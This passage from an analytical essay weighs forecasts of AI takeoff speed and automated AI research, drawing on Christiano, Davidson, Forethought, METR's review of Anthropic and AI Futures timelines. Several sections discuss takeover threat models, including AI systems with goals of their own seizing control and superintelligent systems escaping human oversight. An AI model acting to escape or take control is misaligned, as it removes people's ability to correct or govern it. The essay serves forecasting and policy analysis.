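Christiano therefore said that slower takeoff means faster progress. Yudkowsky thought this was a disingenuous way to put it. A slow takeoff brings large effects earlier relative to superintelligence, but Yudkowsky is right that they need not come earlier on the calendar, because people who expect a slow takeoff often also expect superintelligence later. Christiano's point still matters to anyone planning for superintelligence, because he expects weaker systems to have transformed the world before it arrives.

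Human evolution is the usual counterexample to gradual takeoff. Chimpanzees and people have fairly similar brains, but only people build power stations, so a small change in design seems to have produced an enormous change in power. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. If it had been, it might have produced apes that were moderately good at both. AI developers do select for usefulness at every stage, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly. This weakens the analogy considerably, although developers can select only among the designs they know how to make.

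### The missing piece

People who expect a fast takeoff can accept that worse versions come first but deny that they are nearly as useful. An aeroplane with nine tenths of the lift it needs cannot take off. If AI systems lack an essential ability, such as learning from experience on the job, they might stay marginal until someone adds it and then overtake people within months.

Usefulness can jump even when no piece was missing. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of projects. At 90% it finishes 12%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. A smooth rise in skill at each step therefore takes the system from almost worthless to very valuable for a customer who wants the whole project.

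By Christiano's reasoning, companies would not wait for the 99% system. They would have people check the steps that a weaker system does unreliably, sell the result and spend the money on improvements. A missing ability would probably also appear first in a crude form. This reply fails if the weaker systems need so much checking that nobody saves money by using them.

Evidence from recent models is mixed. The shallow slopes that Mertens and colleagues found on single text tasks fit Christiano's picture, but progress on longer projects looks more abrupt. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), a news report on three lectures by Christiano, gives his figures for a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. The share of these jobs that AI systems did acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in the year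 to November 2026. That is a fast rise, but it took a year, and companies were selling AI systems throughout.

Weaker systems clearly came first, but they have not yet transformed production, which is the part of Christiano's prediction that his definition measures. The job market that McCrory described was still stable, and world output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year.

Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky is one of degree. When the two debated in late 2021, they struggled to find a forecast they disagreed on. They settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put this at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but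 only by about two to one, and it is stronger evidence about how soon AI would do hard mathematics than about whether progress comes in jumps.

### Davidson's three years

In 2023, Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote *Rebooting the Singularity*, proposed a different measure, the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* puts his estimate at about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. It compares the process to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still deadly.

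Davidson's model uses effective computing power, which combines the amount of hardware with how efficiently software uses it. Suppose AI needs ten thousand times as much effective computing power to do every task as to do a fifth of them. If that power grows tenfold a year, AI crosses the gap in four years. If AI systems help with chip design and software, so that growth averages about 22-fold a year, it takes three. The result depends heavily on the size of the gap, which nobody could measure in 2023. If the gap were a hundred times larger, crossing it would take six years at tenfold annual growth.

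The measure has two advantages over world output. It tracks what AI can do, so slow adoption does not distort it, and it starts early enough for people to notice and prepare. But it is hard to tell when AI can do 20% of tasks by value. The freelance test does not settle this, because its jobs are not a representative sample of the economy.

*Rebooting the Singularity* covers a different stretch of time, so its results do not revise the three-year figure, which remains a forecast from 2023.

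### Chess after 1997

The approach and the lag are unusually easy to tell apart in chess, because players have ratings and every match has a date. In 1967 the program Mac Hack played in human tournaments at a rating of roughly 1400, the level of a modest club player. Belle reached master level in 1983, and Deep Thought was beating grandmasters by the end of the 1980s. In 1996 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's Deep Blue by 4–2. In May 1997 Kasparov, then rated about 2800, lost the rematch by 3½–2½. The approach was very gradual, with machines gaining some 1,400 points in thirty years, or a little under 50 a year.

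For years after that, people still contributed to the best chess. In 1998 Kasparov played a match in which both players consulted computers, and these human-computer teams, called "centaurs", soon had their own tournaments. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won a large online event. Hydra, then one of the strongest chess machines, entered without a human partner and did not reach the final. The amateurs' skill was knowing which program to trust in which position.

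The end of this period is harder to date. In a 2014 tournament open to both, centaurs won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42. This suggests that people still added something, but it is weak evidence because the totals aren't adjusted for how many of each took part or how good their hardware was. Later results are harder to interpret because the great majority of games in recent finals of the world correspondence championship, where players may use engines, end in draws, which leaves little room for a person to improve on the machine.

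Human chess knowledge became unnecessary at about the same time. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself, had beaten the leading engine Stockfish in a hundred-game match, winning 28 games and drawing 72.

So the lag in chess was at least eight years, and probably between 17 and 25. Part of it may have been the time the price took to fall. IBM built Deep Blue specially for chess, whereas in 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik on a computer that a hobbyist could have bought. That win is closer to human level at human cost, and measured from 2006, the lag was probably between 8 and 16 years.

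Chess shows that a slow approach is compatible with a fairly short lag, and that people can stay useful for years after losing to a machine. But one game can't be used to predict how long the lag would be elsewhere. Even Go was different: DeepMind's AlphaGo beat its first professional in October 2015 and the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, and Go had nothing like chess's long era of centaurs.

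The lag could be shorter or longer in the economy than it was in chess. It could be shorter if AI systems speed up their own improvement by designing their successors, which chess programs did not do. It could be longer because chess has fixed rules and instant results, and nobody needs a licence to let an engine choose the move. Hospitals and courts could take much longer to hand over decisions. Grandmasters still make a living because audiences want to watch people play, although nobody needs them to find the best move.

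### Where neutrality about takeoff stops

The central claim is neutral about takeoff only where "takeoff" means the approach to human level. The measures in use cover different stretches.

| Measure | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them |
| Christiano's | A four-year doubling of world output | The first one-year doubling |
| Bostrom's | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
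| The lag | Human-level AI | Loss of human relevance |

A slow result on Davidson's measure doesn't count against the central claim, because the measure ends where the lag begins. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense doesn't either, at least on his own timing. If human-level AI arrived at the start of the four-year doubling, people had lost their relevance by the end of the first one-year doubling, and the doublings followed one another directly, the lag would be only about seven years.

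Bostrom, by contrast, measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, and his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. If superintelligence came three hundred years after human-level AI, and people kept doing important research and running their governments in the meantime, the central claim would be false. Someone who expects this has to reject the claim, so it is not entirely neutral about speed.

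A slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense doesn't always contradict the claim, though, because cheap machines of ordinary ability could displace people long before superintelligence arrived. People are still more likely to stay relevant in the meantime if takeoff is slow, since the machines would have fewer advantages over them for longer.

### What Christiano said in November 2026

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. From 9 to 11 November he gave the year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, three evenings hosted by Geoffrey Hinton (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). He spoke for himself and not for OpenAI.

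*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lectures. Christiano opened by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge on Earth as people are now, and that trying to stop them would be as hopeless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real figure was much lower, because he did not expect them to take the fastest path.

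His description of the machines themselves is close to the central claim. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported that in the second lecture he said that, if progress since 2018 was any guide, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published a few days later, he said people would have very little chance of competing with such systems or controlling them. People would lose their place in research and production if they were outcompeted, and their power over decisions if they lost control of the systems.

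His forecasts had moved since earlier statements.

| Subject | Before | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of very powerful AI | In 2023, 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 | About one in three for superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Sustained acceleration of AI progress | In September 2026, 50% | About two thirds |
| Loss of control within a year | In September 2026, 4% | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

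In 2023, Christiano gave very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving within about seven years. He now gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within one year, assuming developers do not slow down. The two forecasts may not refer to exactly the same kind of AI, but his timeline has clearly shortened. The 2023 dates come from the notes to an earlier interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano*, and the new estimate comes from Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

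Christiano's estimate of the risk may not have changed much. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, had put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. In ratio terms, 4% is nearer to 10% than to 1%, so the November wording might describe nearly the same number. His tone had certainly changed, and he told Patel that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed.

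The evidence that he changed his mind about speed is also weaker. Only Infobae reports that he moved from 50% to two thirds, and it adds that he described the underlying data as low-confidence. He had already described a possible explosion in his September statement. He said that once AI had fully automated AI research, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than all the time since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed that would produce superintelligence. He thought full automation could take from several months to several years.

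Christiano told Patel he had made large updates about how quickly this could go and gave two reasons, which thezvi quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The first was how well AI systems were doing at research in computer science and mathematics, where he thought October alone had brought more AI-driven progress than the previous decade. The second was METR's finding, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

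Both reasons bear more directly on the date than on the lag. If human-level AI is six years away at the old pace and the pace doubles, it is three years away, whatever happens afterwards. The lag also depends on whether the loop will keep gaining strength once people have left it. A doubled pace is some evidence that it will, because the gain came despite diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. But this evidence is limited, because people were still doing much of the work.

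In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi points out that small changes in acceleration can also move a date a long way. The post welcomes the shorter forecasts but warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and suggests that many people were only catching up with what AI companies had been saying for months. Partly in line with this, Christiano told Patel that his own most obvious mistake had been to expect slower progress, and that this was already true a year earlier.

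Christiano still thinks weaker systems come first. In 2018, when he wrote about mediocre self-improvers, he predicted AI that speeds up research somewhat before any AI can do all of it. According to thezvi, the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, except for the timing.

On this timing, however, his definition may not match how AI itself develops. World output would have to grow by about 80% in the coming year to complete a four-year doubling by late 2027. If superintelligence arrived by then and output doubled in the year after, this would be a fast takeoff by his 2018 definition, even if every step in AI research had been gradual. If output took a decade to respond, because factories and power stations take time to build, the takeoff could still count as slow, even though machines might by then have taken over both research and government.

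## The version of 2025 and 2026: automated AI research

The forecasts of 2025 and 2026 mostly start from the automation of AI research, a narrower event than human-level AI. It could come earlier, since AI systems would only have to replace the few thousand people who develop the most advanced models. The forecasters also seldom talk about a singularity. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in September 2026, warns of an "intelligence explosion" in which years of AI progress take months or less. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and two people from companies that are automating AI research, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark.

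Recursive self-improvement has already begun if the term means, as it does here, that AI systems do work that produces better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "we are not there yet".

### A workforce of copies

If AI systems could do the work of those few thousand people, a company could run many copies in parallel and add the equivalent of millions of researchers. The copies would build better systems, which would enlarge the workforce again. Solomonoff described a machine community in 1985 that would grow in much the same way, but only as computing got cheaper. Better software could also let companies run more copies on the chips they already have.

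It is harder to say how much faster research would go, because researchers need chips for experiments and copying the researchers doesn't supply any. Suppose the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same. If the speed of research is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), it rises about 32-fold, and three years of progress take five weeks. If it is the harmonic mean, which penalises a shortage of either much more heavily, it slightly less than doubles. The two formulas give almost the same answer when a team grows by a tenth, so a company could learn little about which is more accurate by hiring a few more people.

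The paper, which has 22 authors, says "preliminary evidence" suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, but it doesn't claim to have settled the question. It attributes the view that full automation may come within a few years to "some experts".

They are firmer about the need to prepare. An explosion could bring medical and industrial breakthroughs sooner, but it could also bring cyber attacks, engineered pandemics and mass job losses faster than society could adapt. People might have little oversight of the research, and superintelligent systems could permanently escape human control. A small lead over rivals could become decisive, and the mere prospect of that could start an international conflict.

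GovAI lists three groups of proposals. Governments should be able to monitor the process through auditors inside the companies and compulsory reports on how far AI has automated research, how fast it is progressing and whether it takes part in high-stakes decisions. They should also be able to slow the process, for example with a limit on how fast capabilities advance, the option to shut down experiments, and international agreements that countries can verify. They should prepare society with emergency plans and ways for citizens and courts to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

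A speed limit would require the reports to include a measure of progress that regulators could trust, and the measurements of 2026 show that no one is close to having one.

### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops in which AI could improve AI by writing software, designing better chips, or manufacturing more chips. The table gives the paper's rough figures for each loop. "Acceleration" means that progress keeps speeding up after AI has taken over all the work in the loop. The last column gives the possible growth in effective computing power before physical limits stop it.

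| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies and their suppliers | Many months to fit out factories and print chips | About 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Mining, building and running factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | 10^5, or 10^14 with all the sun's energy |

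The delays are examples of what Ord calls generation time, and they explain why Forethought expects the software loop to come first and to be the most sudden. Software is also the easiest for companies to automate, because they own all the data about how their staff write it. Chip research depends more on specialists who pass on their skills through apprenticeship, and its experiments are physical. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

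The loops would run at the same time, so Forethought also estimates their combined chances of acceleration. Adding chip technology to software raises the chance from about 50% to about 75%, and adding chip production raises it to about 90%. If the three loops' chances were independent, the combined chances would be at least 82% and 96%. Forethought's lower figures make sense if the same mistake, such as underestimating how quickly ideas get harder to find, could affect every loop. All of Forethought's estimates leave out regulation and war, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower.

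The estimate of how much software can improve is the most speculative number in the table. It is based on the assumption that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 calculations to train, while a person learns with about 10^24. Matching the brain's efficiency would bring a gain of 10^5, and the remaining factor of 10^7 is a guess about how far software can go beyond the brain. Physics sets the limits for chips. Present technology might allow another factor of 100, and a factor of a million would bring chips close to Landauer's limit, the least energy that an ordinary computing step can use.

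Forethought describes three scenarios. In the gradual one, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only once robots build the factories, because advances in software and chip design are not enough by themselves. In the bumpy one, software quickly improves by a factor of about a thousand, then stalls until slower feedback loops in hardware take over. In the rapid one, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months, which then shortens the delays in making chips.

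Effective computing power has recently grown about tenfold a year. Forethought thinks it conceivable that growth could eventually peak at a doubling every day or so, about a hundred times as fast. Part of its argument is that fruit fly populations, and so the number of fruit fly brains, can double in days. But Forethought concedes that a fruit fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and a general-purpose chip may be much harder to grow. The argument makes daily doubling hard to rule out but doesn't show that it is likely.

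### Returns above and below 1

A loop's return is the number of times output doubles when research input doubles once. If the return is above 1, the loop accelerates and each doubling takes less time than the one before, while a return below 1 makes each doubling take longer.

Forethought reports that Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate the return for software at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, counting only thinking as input. They started from the history of several areas of AI, in which a doubling of research input brought between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency, and then adjusted for other kinds of progress.

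The range matters more than the central figure. The next table shows how long a thousandfold gain would take if the stock of chips stayed constant, doubling research effort doubled the speed of progress, and the first doubling took three months.

| Return | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
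| 1.0 | The same | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6 years |
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 4,500 years |

A return below 1 means that progress slows again after the jump from automation, unless more chips make up the difference. At a return of 0.8, a thousandfold gain would still come within a decade, and even at 0.4 the first three doublings would take only about three years.

Training time and software limits also reduce the effect of returns above 1. If each doubling required training a new model, which takes about three months, the times in the top two rows would also become 30 months. Returns should fall as software approaches its limits, so a return of 1.2 today wouldn't guarantee that progress would keep accelerating until it reached them.

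The evidence for chips is stronger. Historically, each doubling of all hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys. Thorstad's figures for Moore's law, which he used against the singularity hypothesis, also give a return of about five. But chip research needs laboratories and test factories as well as thinking, and Forethought expects the return on thinking alone to be lower.

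### The companies' own figures

Until November 2026, nearly all the evidence that automation had begun came from the companies themselves. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that by August AI systems were completing 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how the models rate would look like a change in the work itself.

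Even if the 26% is right, making that share of the work instantaneous would speed up research by only about a third if the rest took as long as before. Most of the speed-up so far must come from help with work that people still lead.

The trend is even harder to interpret. A straight line through Anthropic's two figures reaches 100% in November 2027, but an S-shaped curve through the same points passes 90% around January 2027. Neither projection accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder than the rest.

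OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. But a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. A system that needs help partway through such a task can't run a research programme overnight on its own.

OpenAI also rates each new model's ability to improve AI. According to *2027*, a post by therandomarchivist on a personal blog, the company's safety document of 17 November rated a model called Astra 6.2 "High" on this scale. In OpenAI's 2025 rules, "High" meant that a model was as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The top rating, "Critical", was reserved for fully automated AI research or for progress at five times the 2024 pace over several months. If OpenAI still uses those definitions, the rating means that the model can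 greatly help researchers, not that it can replace them. The same post quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement.

Another measure is the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what this implies for a researcher's total output. The increase is less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job, but every standard economic model he tried put it above twofold. For example, if code has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and everything else has two thirds, eight times the code doubles the output, because the cube root of eight is two.

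Kwa assumed that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025 and that code has not become wordier. That is generous to code that models write in bulk. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

Employees' own estimates are much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that in informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and making individual employees faster doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

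The objection to such polls predates this one. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little information because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR (2026) also warns that respondents to its own survey of people who use AI tools struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

The meaning of "four times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having no AI but a technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The writer thought it very unlikely that the systems were worth that much. An employee who makes a chart in one day instead of four has become four times as productive at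 making charts, but the chart may be of little value to the company.

### METR at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to the passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

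METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so in one year Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Anthropic's own estimate, in a document on its Haiku 5.5 model, had been 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

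METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. At that rate, three years of progress would take 21 months. Fitting three years of progress into three months would require a factor of 12, so Anthropic had not had an intelligence explosion as the 22 authors define it.

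A doubled rate of progress also doesn't show that the rate will keep rising, because a single improvement in working methods could double it and leave it there. METR looked for obstacles to further acceleration in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no significant ones for the next 12 months. It added that it wasn't confident and that its understanding had changed several times during the visit. Its finding on experiments bears directly on whether the speed-up would be 32-fold or less than twofold, but people still do much of the work, so nobody has yet seen what happens when the number of researchers grows much faster than the supply of chips.

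People were still in charge of the research. METR heard that progress came more from AI assisting people than from AI working alone, although there were signs that work done by AI alone would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. He wrote, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

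Readers can't check most of this. METR wrote a report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is fair if speed is the danger, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement on a question where METR's own staff disagree.

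There are reasons to trust METR's finding. METR accepts no payment from the companies, though they give it access to their models. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, as Benzinga (2026) reported. METR judged that this account "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so one might have expected it to exaggerate its progress instead. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

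The index itself is a weaker point because it consists of tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI systems may improve faster at these than at other work. A doubled rate on the index also means progress is twice as fast only if each point represents the same amount of progress, which is the difficulty Chalmers had with any scale of intelligence. METR allows that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If the true earlier rate was a quarter higher than the measured one, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR also gives reasons its guess might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen again very recently.

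### The case that little has changed

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks such measurements track the wrong thing. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on what AI does inside those companies. According to the charts he criticises, by 2027 AI systems should be able to complete tasks that would take a person years. Naam accepts that the systems are impressive, but he finds that real research is much messier than the tests and that AI can manage only far shorter stretches of it.

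Naam's most important evidence is that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The gap between forecast and practice was therefore widening. He attributes this to the way people build tests, because a computer has to be able to mark the answers right or wrong, which favours neat tasks over the kind that make up most of a working day.

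This is good evidence against reading METR's task lengths as a description of ordinary work, and real work decides whether people remain relevant. But four months is a short period, and the success rate depends on what the staff choose to hand over. If they give a better model vaguer and more ambitious jobs, the measured task length can stay flat while the model improves. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed, so his findings and METR's come from different companies.

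The two could also both be right. AI might be improving twice as fast at well-specified tasks but hardly any faster at messy ones. The future of the loop would then depend on how much of AI research is well specified. Training runs suit AI systems because they end with a score. There is no such score for deciding which idea deserves a month of a company's computing power, and many forecasters now treat that judgement, which they call research taste, as the main thing people still contribute.

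Other sceptics accept that progress has accelerated but not that automated AI research is the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not used. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new method like this can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop. Reasoning models explain less of METR's result, though, because companies were already releasing them in late 2024, during METR's baseline period.

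Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations for the jump in Anthropic's scores earlier in 2026. The jump might have been chance, since it rested on one model, or Anthropic might have been catching up after a weak period. The company might have spent unusually heavily on training, which brings future progress forward but can't continue at the same rate. AI systems might have learned general skills for working independently. AI might also have made the researchers about three times as fast, though Todd doubts this.

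METR's data have since weakened two of these explanations. Later models continued the faster trend, which makes chance less likely, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Anthropic may still have been catching up, and one company's data can't refute that. If AI caused most of the speed-up, other companies that use AI as heavily should show a similar one. The most useful next test would be to examine OpenAI or Google with the same access.

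### Dates for a superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group has since revised its dates several times, sometimes to earlier and sometimes to later.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. If that pace had continued, the rise to superintelligence would have come between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had revised the 65% figure to about 75%.

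The group defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. A superhuman AI researcher is a more advanced milestone. A company with one would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's median was about 2030.

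On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed things down. They calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the original scenario. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. According to thezvi, the group also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Christiano shortened his own forecast in the same week.

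METR's report was the largest single reason for the change, so its uncertainty carries over to the new dates, and the method of extrapolation adds more. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to take the speed-up that AI gives to coders, subtract 1 and assume that the remainder keeps doubling. By METR's figures, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, so the same method would start from a remainder of 0.7. After a year, progress would be 6.6 times as fast if the remainder doubles every four months, but only three times as fast if it doubles every eight. With METR's low figure of 1.3, doubling every four months also gives about three.

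thezvi considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That seems a better reading of evidence that comes mainly from one company in one year. It is still a remarkably early date, and a forecaster who gave 2027 no real chance would have to explain away both METR's findings and the companies' own reports.

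### What the trigger leaves open

If a company no longer wanted its human researchers, a few thousand people would have become irrelevant to one kind of work. The central claim is about everyone, and none of these measurements covers the several steps from one to the other.

The trigger might come well before human-level AI. A system could be the best AI researcher in the world and still be unable to manage a building site or win a customer's trust. Automated research would then bring forward the arrival of human-level AI, but the lag would not yet have begun. The narrower trigger makes the forecasts easier to test, but people would at first learn mostly about timing.

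This version gives some reason to expect a short lag, as Yudkowsky's account did, because the loop would already be running when AI reached human level. In fields where the work is done on a computer, such as mathematics, human researchers might become irrelevant almost at once. In other fields, the time needed for experiments would limit the speed of progress. A medical trial that follows patients for five years would take just as long even if an AI had designed the drug quickly.

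Production depends on how many machines there are. Suppose that when AI reached human level, the world's chips could run the equivalent of ten million workers. About 3.5 billion people work, so replacing all of them would take 350 times as many, or between eight and nine doublings. That would take about two years if better software doubled the number every three months. It would take more than eight years if software stalled, as in Forethought's bumpy scenario, and only the supply of chips grew, doubling every year. Either is fast enough for the central claim. But many of those people work with their hands, and software can't replace them without robots. The lag in production therefore depends on the slowest of the three loops, and the measurements of 2026 provide almost no information about that loop.

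Forethought expects an explosion in software alone to concentrate power among the owners of existing chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States and possibly in a single company. If chip technology also mattered, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have some influence. If the whole industrial base mattered, China and the Gulf states would have some too. In each case people would still hold the power, though perhaps very few of them, so humans would not yet be irrelevant.

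The 22 authors fear both that a few people will hold unchecked power and that nobody will control the machines. Courts and legislatures could in principle restrain a company's owners, but they could do much less about a system that no longer obeyed even its owners.

Forecasters don't always say what they mean by humanity losing control of its future. After METR's report, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon complained, in an exchange that thezvi reprints, that some people use such phrases for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. The AI Futures milestones don't resolve this ambiguity, because they depend on whether a company would rather give up its researchers or its AI systems, and so assume that someone at the company can still choose.

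## Transformative AI defined by economic change

Another common approach defines powerful AI by how much it changes the world, whatever the systems themselves are like, whereas the AI Futures milestones describe what AI can do inside one company. The standard definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he called AI transformative if it brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

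Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect because he was deciding what to fund. Open Philanthropy compared causes by how many people they affect and how deeply, so it didn't matter whether a machine was conscious or had every human ability. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it couldn't run a shop. Terms such as "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" exclude that system because they require broad ability. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly points out that such terms imply people should mostly be concerned about human-like or very general systems. Karnofsky also thought there were many routes to transformative AI, some of which would not require copying most of what the brain does. This was partly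 why he gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

Because the definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI is transformative if it meets any of three conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people.
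- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The second condition is a test of ability, since AI could meet it before anyone lost a job. Karnofsky acknowledges that neither definition strictly implies the other. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it had in mind a much larger change than people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

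### Faster growth without displacement, and displacement without faster growth

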